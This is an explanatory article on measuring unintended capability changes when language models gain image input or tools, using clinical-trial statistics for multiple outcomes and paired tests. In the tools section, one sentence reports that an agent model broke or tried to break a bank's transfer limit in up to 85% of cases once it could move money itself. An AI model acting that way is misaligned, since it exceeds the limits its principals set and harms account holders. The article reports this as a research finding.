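# Evaluating what else changed when a model gains a new modality

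## How a model gains a modality or a tool, and what else can change

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers often train a finished text model further to handle another modality, meaning a kind of input or output such as images, audio or video. This is called modality extension. Developers also give models tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Either update can cause off-target changes, which are gains or losses in abilities other than the one the developers meant to add.

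GLM-5V-Turbo, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is a typical case. It reads screenshots, documents and video, and was developed from a language-only model, GLM-5-Turbo. The technical report *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) gives strong image results, such as 94.8 on a test of turning web page designs into code. It also compares the two models on text programming and on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself. Of the eight scores in this comparison, five rose and three fell. The score for exploring a code repository rose from 68.9 to 72.2, while the score for one set of agent tasks fell from 60.6 to 57.6. The report's overview lists front-end web programming among the gains, but its table shows a small drop, from 69.4 to 68.4.

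The evaluation doesn't test text-only mathematics, instruction following or refusal of harmful requests. The model may have improved or declined at any of these. The developers have some reason to expect such changes, because they write that abilities left out of the last stage of training sometimes declined, especially those least like the tasks in that stage. How likely such changes are, and where to look for them, depends on how the model gained the new skill.

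### Attaching an image reader to a frozen model

*Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as having three parts. An encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, roughly one for each patch of the image. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses internally for words. The language model then reads the converted patches together with the question. In symbols, the language model *f* receives [*P*(*E*(*x*)); *q*], where *x* is the image, *q* is the question, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the projector.

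The approach that takes the least compute is to freeze *f* and train only the parts around it. The idea dates back at least to *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, recently applied it to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion weights, by training a projector with 50 million. According to Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the public description of the result, the text weights are byte-identical to the original release. So when a prompt contains only text, the input is *q* alone and *f* is the same function as before. Under the same settings, text-only answers cannot get worse or better, so there is little reason to rerun the old text tests.

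Prompts that contain an image have no such guarantee. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the same questions with and without their pictures. On one task, about surface reflectance, accuracy was 14.1 points lower with the picture. The projector had been trained on only one image at a time, and on questions with several pictures, 44.5% of responses contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% when the pictures were missing.

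The training examples also had an odder effect. Because they gave answers without written reasoning, models often stopped reasoning after that stage when given an image, even with their reasoning mode switched on. In the smallest model, only 19% of responses on one image benchmark still contained any reasoning, though larger models kept more of it. A second stage of training restored the reasoning. The language model's weights had not changed, but the projector's output had come to work like an instruction in the prompt, as Lee and colleagues explain when discussing the method's limits. A useful test for this route is therefore to pair an image with a question that the model could already answer.

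Freezing the encoder weakens the model's vision. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a limit on how well the system can relate images to words, because the encoder never adapts to the language task.

### Training the language model's weights too

Many developers instead train the language model itself when they add images. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) describes the recipe for LLaVA, a widely copied open model. Engineers first train only the projector on captioned images, keeping the language model frozen. Then they unfreeze the language model and train the two together on questions about images.

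That second stage can cause catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier abilities through further training. The same weights are used for arithmetic, French and refusing dangerous requests, and each training step shifts them in whatever direction lowers the error on the current data. If that data consists only of questions about photographs, training does not penalise a shift that makes the model worse at arithmetic. Mixing in some of the original training data adds that penalty, but outsiders who extend an open model seldom have that data.

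The same training can also add knowledge. Captions and questions about images contain facts and common sense that also help on text tests. Srivastava and colleagues tentatively suggest that this explains their mixed result, in which five of the nine models they trained with the LLaVA recipe lost text accuracy and four gained it. For this route, evaluators can't safely assume whether an off-target change will be a gain or a loss, let alone how large it will be.

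A collapsed score does not prove that the ability is gone. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studies a model that had been heavily trained on formal mathematical proofs. Its accuracy on a general test of calling tools had dropped from 89.4% to nearly zero. Just 100 examples of tool use, all from the proof language Lean, restored a substantial part of the general skill, so much of what looked erased was only suppressed. A suppressed ability is as bad as a lost one for users on the day of release, but a developer can restore it far more easily.

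### Training on images from the start

In the third route, developers mix images and text during base training instead of starting from a finished text model. KrASIA's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* calls this approach native multimodality. It has spread quickly, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models that were trained on visual data at this stage.

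Here the worry is competition more than overwriting, because images and text draw on the same limited set of weights. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, measured the effect by fixing the total training data at 56 billion tokens (word pieces or image pieces) and moving only the point at which captioned images came in. Their yardstick was loss, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. In a model with one billion weights:

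| When images enter | Image share of the data from then on | Text loss | Accuracy on a sentence-completion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first step | 45% | 3.03 | 48.6% |
| Late | 78% | 3.16 | 45.7% |
| After all the text | 100% | 5.85 | 31.4% |

Language ability suffers more when images make up a larger share of the training data. Delaying the images concentrates them at the end of training, and if that final block contains no text, language ability collapses. The penalty on text performance did not shrink as the models grew from 189 million to 3.5 billion weights, but it is not known whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

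Studies disagree about whether introducing images late mainly hurts text or vision. Liew and colleagues found that the delay hurt text. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), however, a longer text-only phase before the images brought small gains on text, which levelled off, and a steep loss on image tasks. The recipes differ, so the direction of the trade-off probably depends on details such as whether the total amount of text stays fixed. Results also depend on when the model is tested. According to KrASIA, the developers of Kimi K2.5 saw text ability dip after they introduced images late and then gradually recover, so tests during and after the dip would support opposite conclusions.

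Joint training can also leave text performance roughly unchanged. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) trained every model on the same 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The average score across 16 text benchmarks stayed level, and performance on text-only questions about mazes and maps improved. The level average is weak reassurance, because gains on some benchmarks can hide losses on others. The paper's design is more useful than that average. A jointly trained model has no text-only predecessor, so an off-target change can only mean a difference from a text-only twin trained on the same text. The paper built such twins with up to 3 billion weights, but a developer seems unlikely to pay for one at the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

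### Two ways to add a tool

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for giving models tools, which again differ mainly in whether they change the model's weights.

One way to teach a model to use tools is to train it on records of a model calling a tool, reading the result and carrying on. Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own attempts succeed. Both methods change the weights, so both can cause forgetting or bring side benefits. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-weight model was trained on several such sets of records, most sets raised its reasoning scores, but all of them lowered its scores on knowledge tests. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) describes a training method that avoided such a loss, leaving performance without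 tools unchanged.

The other way to add a tool leaves the weights unchanged. A developer describes the tool in the prompt, and the surrounding software runs whatever call the model produces. Although this resembles the frozen route for images, it doesn't give the same protection against changes in answers to ordinary text questions, because the tool description is usually in every prompt, while an image is present only when a user sends one.

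Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, found that giving a model an irrelevant tool can make it fail easy questions. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and put them to six models, first with no tool and then with a related tool that was no help, such as a live weather service beside a question about the atmosphere. On average, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It often replied that it could only provide, for example, weather information. A short instruction saying that tools are optional restored most of the lost answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, each question was asked once per condition, and two of the six models hardly changed, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product, but Flash-Lite's 76-point drop is too large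 to be noise.

The software around the model also matters. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two agent frameworks running the same models. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons in one framework and rose in three of four in the other.

Tools can also change things that accuracy doesn't measure. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found that a code-running tool raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 points but made the reasoning behind the answers worse. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, report that in conversation, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking a bank's transfer limit, but when it could move the money itself, it broke the limit or tried to in up to 85% of cases, depending on the wording.

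### Telling a change from noise

A 76-point drop is obvious without statistics, but most off-target changes are closer in size to GLM-5V-Turbo's one-point loss in front-end programming. Z.ai published that result without a margin of error.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is partly luck, because other questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different number. Zhu and colleagues use a 198-question version of GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. Suppose a text model gets 50% of these questions right and its image-reading successor gets 45%.

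The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Here it is about 0.32, so luck alone would produce such a gap nearly one time in three. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true difference, calculated by a method whose ranges include that difference in 95% of repetitions. In the example, the interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 5.

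Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. If the successor is five points worse, a 198-question test will reach significance only about 17% of the time. With 5,000 questions, the size of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the figure is above 99%. These calculations treat the two models' answers as independent, and comparing them question by question usually gives higher power. When a test is meant to certify that an update is safe, power is the probability that a safe update passes.

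The interval is often the most informative of the three. When Lee and colleagues made test images 50% brighter, accuracy fell by 0.69 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.66 to a gain of 1.27. The loss is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of 2.5 points, so a release note reporting "no loss" would be wrong.

Such a note would risk a missed harm, which is a real loss that goes undetected because the test was too small or nobody ran it. The opposite error is a false claim of improvement, in which a developer announces a gain that was due to chance. If an update changes nothing, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of twenty independent benchmarks will show a statistically significant gain.

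The obvious ways to reduce missed harms and false claims work against each other. A developer can miss fewer harms by testing more abilities, but each added benchmark is another chance for a lucky gain to appear and be announced. The developer can make fewer false claims by demanding stronger evidence, such as a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, but the 198-question test's power to detect that five-point loss then falls from 17% to 2%. More questions per benchmark would reduce both errors, but good questions are expensive, and agent tasks are slow to write and run. Clinical trials, which can enrol only a limited number of patients, allocate the allowed risk of error by ranking their outcomes before any results come in.

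## How clinical trials handle outcomes beyond the main one

A clinical trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who take something else, usually a dummy pill or an older drug. The staff record many outcomes, also called "endpoints". In a trial of a heart drug, they might count deaths, strokes and hospital stays, measure blood pressure, and write down every side effect that patients report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States and what the labels may claim. Its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives non-binding advice on trials with many outcomes.

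### Ranking the outcomes in advance

The primary outcome determines whether a trial has met its objective, and the drug's approval depends on it. Secondary outcomes can show further benefits. If the primary outcome is fewer hospital admissions for heart failure, for example, a secondary one might be longer survival. The company can claim that benefit too if the drug first succeeded on the primary outcome and the plan for limiting false findings covered the secondary one. All other outcomes are exploratory. They can suggest what to test in the next trial but generally don't support conclusions, so the FDA doesn't ask for a correction for multiple testing.

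Whether an outcome is primary or secondary doesn't depend only on its importance. Many cancer trials make survival a secondary outcome, even though it matters most to patients, because a treatment's effect shows up sooner and more often in tumour growth. Similarly, a developer adding image input to a model might make image understanding the primary outcome and refusal of dangerous requests a secondary one, without considering refusal less important.

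Some trials have several primary outcomes, and whether they need a correction depends on what counts as success. A burn treatment might succeed by either speeding wound closure or reducing scarring. That gives a useless drug two chances to pass by luck, so the analysts have to correct for two tests. For migraine, FDA describes a stricter rule: a drug must relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. A useless drug would have to pass both tests by luck, so no correction is needed, but the trial loses power. If it has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

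This loss grows quickly with the number of tests. Suppose a developer releases an updated model only if it passes ten independent tests for lost abilities, and a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each one. The harmless update would pass all ten about 11% of the time.

Researchers can also combine several outcomes into one, such as "heart attack, stroke or death", and run a single test on it. The FDA warns that the combined outcome can improve while its most serious component gets worse, and asks companies to report each component as well. An average score over many benchmarks can likewise rise while the score on the most important one falls.

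Companies should write all of this down before the trial, including the time points, patient groups, doses and analyses. They should not change the analysis plan once they know who took which drug and have begun the analysis. This is partly because a correction for multiple tests divides a fixed allowance of error among them, so the number of tests must be known. Analysts who look at twenty results and choose the best have in effect run twenty tests, even if they report only one. People who evaluate language models face many similar choices, such as how to word the prompt, how many attempts to allow per question and how to score answers.

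### How false findings accumulate

Suppose an update has no effect on any of *m* abilities, and an evaluator tests each ability at the usual 5% threshold. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95^*m*

If a treatment has no real effects and each outcome is tested independently at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false positive is 5% for one test, 23% for five, and 64% for twenty. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where a family is a set of tests that an analyst considers together.

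The 64% includes false losses as well as false gains, so it is higher than the 40% chance of a false gain alone. The FDA counts only false gains, at 2.5% per test, because its main concern is an ineffective drug that appears to work. It puts the chance of at least one false gain at about 5% for two outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Correlated outcomes tend to raise this chance less, since a lucky result on one often comes with a lucky result on another.

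### Five correction procedures

Suppose a developer adds image input to a text model and names five text abilities as secondary outcomes. All five scores rise, with p-values of 0.001 for coding, 0.012 for mathematics, 0.02 for instruction following, 0.045 for translation and 0.20 for general knowledge. Without correction, the developer would claim four improvements.

The **Bonferroni correction**, the simplest method, divides the 5% allowance by the number of tests. With five tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only coding passes. The probability of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate error probabilities, which is five times 1%, or 5%, however the outcomes are correlated. The shares can be unequal if the plan fixes them in advance. For example, a developer could give mathematics 2% and the other four abilities 0.75% each.

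**Holm.** This procedure starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Coding has the smallest p-value, 0.001, which is below 0.05/5 = 0.01. It passes.
2. Four tests remain, so the next threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Mathematics passes with 0.012.
3. Three tests remain, so the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. Instruction following fails with 0.02, and the procedure stops.

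The developer can claim two improvements. Holm allows the second claim while still keeping the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose that three of the five abilities haven't changed. Before the first false finding, the procedure can have passed at most the two abilities that did change, so at least three tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/3. Each of the three unchanged abilities has at most a 0.05/3 chance of meeting that threshold, so the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of unchanged abilities.

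Holm never yields fewer findings than equal-share Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions. The related Hochberg procedure uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. It sometimes yields more findings than Holm, though here it also yields two. The FDA cautions that Hochberg can fail to control the error rate when outcomes are negatively correlated.

The **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure**, proposed in 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the findings an analyst declares. The analyst ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with 0.05 × *k*/*m*. In the example, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value. General knowledge fails because 0.20 is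 above 0.05, and translation narrowly fails because 0.045 is above 0.04. Instruction following passes because 0.02 is below 0.03, so the developer can claim three improvements.

If nothing has changed, this method also keeps the chance of any false finding to 5%, at least when the tests are independent. When some effects are real, it allows more false findings than Holm does. It is therefore better suited to finding leads to investigate than to choosing which improvements to advertise, since each advertised improvement may influence somebody's decision. The appendix to FDA's guidance describes eight methods but doesn't include this one.

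| Ability | p-value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.001 | claim | claim | claim | claim |
| Mathematics | 0.012 | claim | no claim | claim | claim |
| Instruction following | 0.02 | claim | no claim | no claim | claim |
| Translation | 0.045 | claim | no claim | no claim | no claim |
| General knowledge | 0.20 | no claim | no claim | no claim | no claim |
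| Total claims | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In **fixed-sequence testing**, the developer puts the outcomes in order before seeing any results, then tests each at the full 5% until one fails. The 5% doesn't need to be divided among the outcomes, because a false finding can occur only if the first unchanged ability in the sequence passes by luck, and that has at most a 5% chance. With the order in the table, the developer could claim four improvements, as many as with no correction. If general knowledge came first, the developer could claim none. FDA gives an example in which the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second would have passed Bonferroni, but under the fixed sequence it doesn't count because the first failed. The method therefore suits cases where there is good reason to expect one effect before another.

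**Gatekeeping** applies the same idea to whole families of outcomes. In the serial form, analysts test the secondary outcomes only if all the primary ones succeed. The secondary family then gets the full 5% allowance, which analysts can divide using Holm's method or another suitable one. In the example, if image understanding improved significantly, the developer could test the text outcomes with Holm's method and claim improvements in coding and mathematics. If image understanding had not improved, the developer could claim no text improvement, whatever the p-values. A parallel version allows secondary testing after at least one primary success, but passes on only the share of the allowance that the successful tests had used.

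A gate, which allows tests of secondary outcomes only if the main one succeeds, makes sense for claims of benefit. Applying it to harms would be dangerous, because an image update that fails at its main purpose can still damage the model's text abilities, and evaluators would skip the tests for that damage.

### A survival benefit that a larger trial did not confirm

In the ELITE trial, a striking result came from outside the main outcomes. *Randomised trial of losartan versus captopril in patients over 65* (1997) describes 722 older patients with heart failure. For 48 weeks, 352 took losartan, then a newer drug, and 370 took captopril, one of an established class of drugs called ACE inhibitors. The primary outcome was lasting kidney trouble, measured as a persistent rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It occurred in 10.5% of both groups. The secondary outcome, death or hospital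 admission for heart failure, occurred in 9.4% of the losartan group and 13.2% of the captopril group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075).

Total mortality, one of four further measures of benefit, was 4.8% with losartan and 8.7% with captopril, a 46% reduction in risk (95% confidence interval 5% to 69%, p = 0.035).

Under the ranking that FDA now recommends, the lower mortality in the losartan group would be an exploratory result. Serial testing would have stopped at the primary outcome, which showed no difference, and the secondary outcome had failed as well. A Bonferroni correction for all six outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.0083. The percentages correspond to about 17 deaths in the losartan group and 32 in the other group. By a simple comparison of the two proportions, two more deaths in the losartan group would have raised the p-value above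 0.05. The ELITE investigators called the lower mortality "unexpected" and already had a larger trial in progress.

That trial was ELITE II, with 3,152 patients and death from any cause as its primary outcome. In *Effect of losartan compared with captopril on mortality*, Pitt, Poole-Wilson and colleagues (2000) reported that 11.7% of patients died each year on losartan and 10.4% on captopril. The hazard ratio was 1.13, meaning the death rate was 13% higher with losartan, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.35. Losartan might therefore have lowered the death rate by about 5% or raised it by about a third, but the 46% reduction was far outside that range. Pitt and colleagues concluded that ACE inhibitors should remain the first treatment.

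Another ELITE result from outside the ranked outcomes did hold up. In the first trial, 12.2% of losartan patients and 20.8% of captopril patients stopped treatment because of side effects (p = 0.002). In the second, 9.7% and 14.7% did. This result had a much smaller p-value than the one that didn't hold up, and it had a plausible explanation, since captopril often causes a cough. A result that the plan ranked low can still be true, but it needs stronger evidence, and usually a new trial, before anyone relies on it.

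### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

In the VIGOR trial, the important result outside the primary outcome was a harm. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a new painkiller, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), was easier on the stomach and gut than the older naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and followed them for a median of nine months. The primary outcome was a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event in the upper gut. There were 2.1 such events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 4.5 with naproxen (p < 0.001).

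Heart attacks, however, were more common with rofecoxib, affecting 0.4% of patients against 0.1% with naproxen. The article presented this as a lower rate with naproxen rather than a higher rate with rofecoxib. That reading had some basis, since naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and the investigators had foreseen a possible difference. Independent committees reviewed the cardiovascular events for a future pooled analysis, but the trial's design didn't specify a separate analysis of them.

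VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could measure only the difference between rofecoxib and naproxen. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) pointed out in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* that harm from rofecoxib, protection from naproxen or both could explain that difference. Using data that the trial's sponsor had submitted to the FDA, they described a wider set of serious clotting events, which had affected 45 rofecoxib patients and 20 naproxen patients. They then compared VIGOR with the placebo groups of four aspirin trials. The yearly heart attack rate was 0.52% in those groups and 0.74% among VIGOR's rofecoxib patients. This suggested harm, but rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack, so they treated the comparison as a warning and called for further trials.

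*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) provided much better evidence by combining 18 randomised trials. In the data available by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib already had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of the comparison groups. The paper found little evidence that the excess depended on whether the comparison group took naproxen, a different painkiller or a placebo. Observational studies suggested that naproxen lowers heart attack risk by about 14%. That effect alone would make a harmless drug look about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, but the ratio in VIGOR was above four.

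Merck withdrew its drug rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. *ADAPT* (Nissen, 2006) reports that the company did so after the safety board of a placebo-controlled trial in patients with colon polyps recommended stopping the trial. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 clotting events occurred with rofecoxib in that trial and 26 with placebo.

*Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by editors of the journal that published the original article, reported that the article had also left out data. The article's percentages were calculated from 17 heart attacks with rofecoxib and 4 with naproxen, omitting three more in the rofecoxib group. Adding them raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. At least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication.

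A plan that named heart attacks as a safety outcome and specified how to analyze them would have left less room for omissions. But only another comparison group could have shown which drug was responsible. Developers face the same ambiguity when they compare an updated model with a competitor's, because either model may be responsible for a difference in results. They can avoid it by comparing the updated model with its predecessor.

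### Why trials treat harms differently

Investigators choose a few benefits to test, but they can't list every harm in advance, so they record whatever goes wrong during a trial, including events that may have nothing to do with the drug. In the VIGOR trial, Bombardier and colleagues assessed general safety by calculating a 95% confidence interval for the difference in each kind of adverse event, and they don't mention correcting for the number of kinds.

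FDA expects a correction for multiple comparisons when a company prespecifies safety outcomes for formal testing. Its guidance mainly concerns claims that a drug works and doesn't cover other safety analyses. Researchers usually don't correct those analyses, which makes sense because a missed harm can injure patients for years, while a false alarm leads to another look at the data and perhaps another trial. Correction matters more for claims of benefit, since a false one can put a useless drug on the market.

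A strict correction could have led analysts to dismiss the difference in heart attacks in VIGOR as possible chance. The published figures were 17 heart attacks against 4, in groups with almost equal follow-up, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.007. A Bonferroni correction for only ten kinds of adverse event would have required a p-value below 0.005. Including the three missing cases lowers the p-value to about 0.0015, which would pass a correction for ten kinds of event but fail one for fifty.

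Dropping the correction for multiple comparisons produces false alarms. Among 100 kinds of event with no real difference, about five will have p-values below 0.05. Trialists therefore treat such a result as a signal and ask whether there is a plausible mechanism and whether other trials show the same pattern. Evaluators of language models can often test the result directly by writing new questions on the same ability and running both versions of the model again, which is far quicker than enrolling thousands of patients.

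A non-significant p-value doesn't establish safety either. Most VIGOR patients had no medical reason to take aspirin, and the article reported no significant difference in heart attacks among them, based on 9 in one arm and 4 in the other. The three missing cases were all in this group, and including them changed the counts to 12 and 4, for a relative risk of 3.00 with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 12.78. The difference was still not significant, but the data were compatible with a nearly thirteenfold risk. To support a claim of safety, a trial has to rule out harm larger than a limit fixed in advance, which is the purpose of a non-inferiority test.

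### Outcomes that change after registration

Prespecification helps readers only if the published report follows the plan. Trialists usually have to enter their planned outcomes in a public registry before a trial begins, so outsiders can check. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, with the registry entry. They applied the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which allow trialists to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

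Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors didn't identify as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, so few readers would have noticed the discrepancies.

These undisclosed changes undermine every procedure in the table above. To apply Bonferroni, a reader has to know how many outcomes the trialists tested. When a paper omits almost half of the planned secondary outcomes and adds several new ones, the reader can't know that number, or whether the missing results were less favorable.

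The study counted trivial and serious omissions alike, so it did not show that 58 trials reached wrong conclusions. It also didn't measure whether the switches favoured significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of that question, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors objected to the whole approach, including those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, who wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", since plans can turn out to be poor and researchers may have good reasons to depart from them. They are right, but CONSORT already allows for such departures. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes after writing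 their own protocol, and they identify both as late additions in their article. Two journals also argued that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned outcomes they printed.

### Lost power and arbitrary families

One part of the main objection to correcting for multiplicity is that stricter thresholds reduce statistical power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has about 59% power when a Bonferroni correction divides that threshold among five tests, and about 41% with twenty.

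Larger samples can restore that power, and the amount of data needed grows more slowly than the number of tests. Restoring 80% power takes about 49% more data per test for five tests, 90% more for twenty, and 140% more for a hundred. This works well when more data are available, but it helps less with a small fixed benchmark such as the 198-question version of GPQA. There, it is better to name fewer secondary outcomes, as FDA suggests, and leave the rest exploratory. Holm also recovers some of the lost power without needing more data or loosening error control.

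The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because a correction depends on which tests belong to the same family, and a family seems to have no natural boundary. In the example, the mathematics gain had a p-value of 0.012. The developer could claim it after testing mathematics alone, or after testing five abilities with Holm. If those five were part of a family of twenty and no other result was strong, the same gain would fail, even though the model's mathematics had not changed. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would mean correcting for every test a company has ever run.

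The best reply is to define a family as the tests that could support the same claim. If a developer will announce that "adding images improved text ability" when any one of twenty text scores rises, all twenty tests belong together, because each is another chance to make that announcement falsely. A test of battery use on phones doesn't belong, because no result on it could support the claim. This follows the logic of FDA's burn and migraine examples, where the need for a correction depends on which results would count as success. Two sensible people could still define the family differently. Prespecification stops them from choosing a definition after seeing which one gives the better result, and publishing every uncorrected p-value lets readers apply a different definition.

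The choice matters more for some methods than for others. Suppose the developer in the example adds ten image benchmarks to the five text abilities, and the model improves greatly on all ten, with p-values of 0.0001. Bonferroni still allows one text claim and Holm still allows two. Benjamini-Hochberg now allows four, because the ten easy successes raise the threshold for translation from 0.04 to about 0.047. The false discovery rate is still controlled across all fifteen results, but no longer across the text claims alone. A developer who uses this method should therefore keep the skill the update was meant to add in a separate family from the abilities it might have changed by accident.

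## How to tell whether a new version got worse

Suppose a developer trains a text model to read images and wants to know whether it has become worse at mathematics. On the same 1,000 text-only questions, the old version gets 70% right and the new one gets 68%. Whether the two-point drop is luck depends on how often the two versions differ on the same question, which the percentages don't show.

### Counting flips

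| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 260 |

The two versions had the same result on 900 of the 1,000 questions, so those questions can't show which version is better. All the evidence is in the 100 flips, the questions that only one version answered correctly. The old version answered 60 of these correctly and the new version answered 40, and that difference of 20 questions in 1,000 is the two-point drop.

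If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is then the probability of at least 60 heads in 100 tosses. With *b* losses, *c* gains and *k* = *b* + *c* flips in total, it is

*p* = [C(*k*, *b*) + C(*k*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*k*, *k*)] / 2^*k*

where C(*k*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* flips out of *k*. In the example *p* is about 0.03.

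This is the exact one-sided form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for detecting losses in language models. It looks only for losses. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives about 0.06, so the developer has to choose the direction before seeing any scores.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as independent. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measurement, would then be

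√(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32/1,000) ≈ 2.1 points

and the p-value would be about 0.17. That calculation would be right if each version had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, because one set might have been harder. Here both versions answered the same questions, so luck in the difficulty of the set mostly cancels out. To calculate the correct standard error, score each question −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. When the two versions are about equally accurate, the variance of these scores is close to the flip rate *f*, which is 10% here. The standard error of the change over *n* questions is therefore √(*f*/*n*), or 1.0 point, about half the naive figure.

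Pairing helps most when the two models are similar. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models from three families on 1,497 shared questions. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference only from about 1.6 points to 1.3, because unrelated models disagree on many questions. A model and its successor usually disagree on fewer questions.

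Kübler and colleagues tried the test on compressed models, which store their weights or other internal numbers less precisely to save memory. They put 25,282 questions from six benchmarks to several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One compressed version had a flip rate of 9.0%, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). Another had a flip rate of 8.7%, but its accuracy rose by 0.04 points. A high flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model got worse. Even the unchanged model, run a second time with the same settings, flipped on 1.3% of questions because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

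A model's score can also stay the same while its answers change. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question test, 17% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 17% went from wrong to right. Someone who relied on the old model for the first group of questions would notice the change.

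McNemar's test only works when each answer is marked right or wrong. For graded answers, such as essay scores, an evaluator can swap the old and new scores on a random subset of questions, repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped data show a loss at least as large as the real one.

Outsiders can run any of these tests only if the developer publishes the result for each question. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions across many academic subjects. Only the totals were public, so the analysis had to treat the models' scores as independent. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Results for each question might have shown significant differences between some of those models.

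### Questions that come in groups

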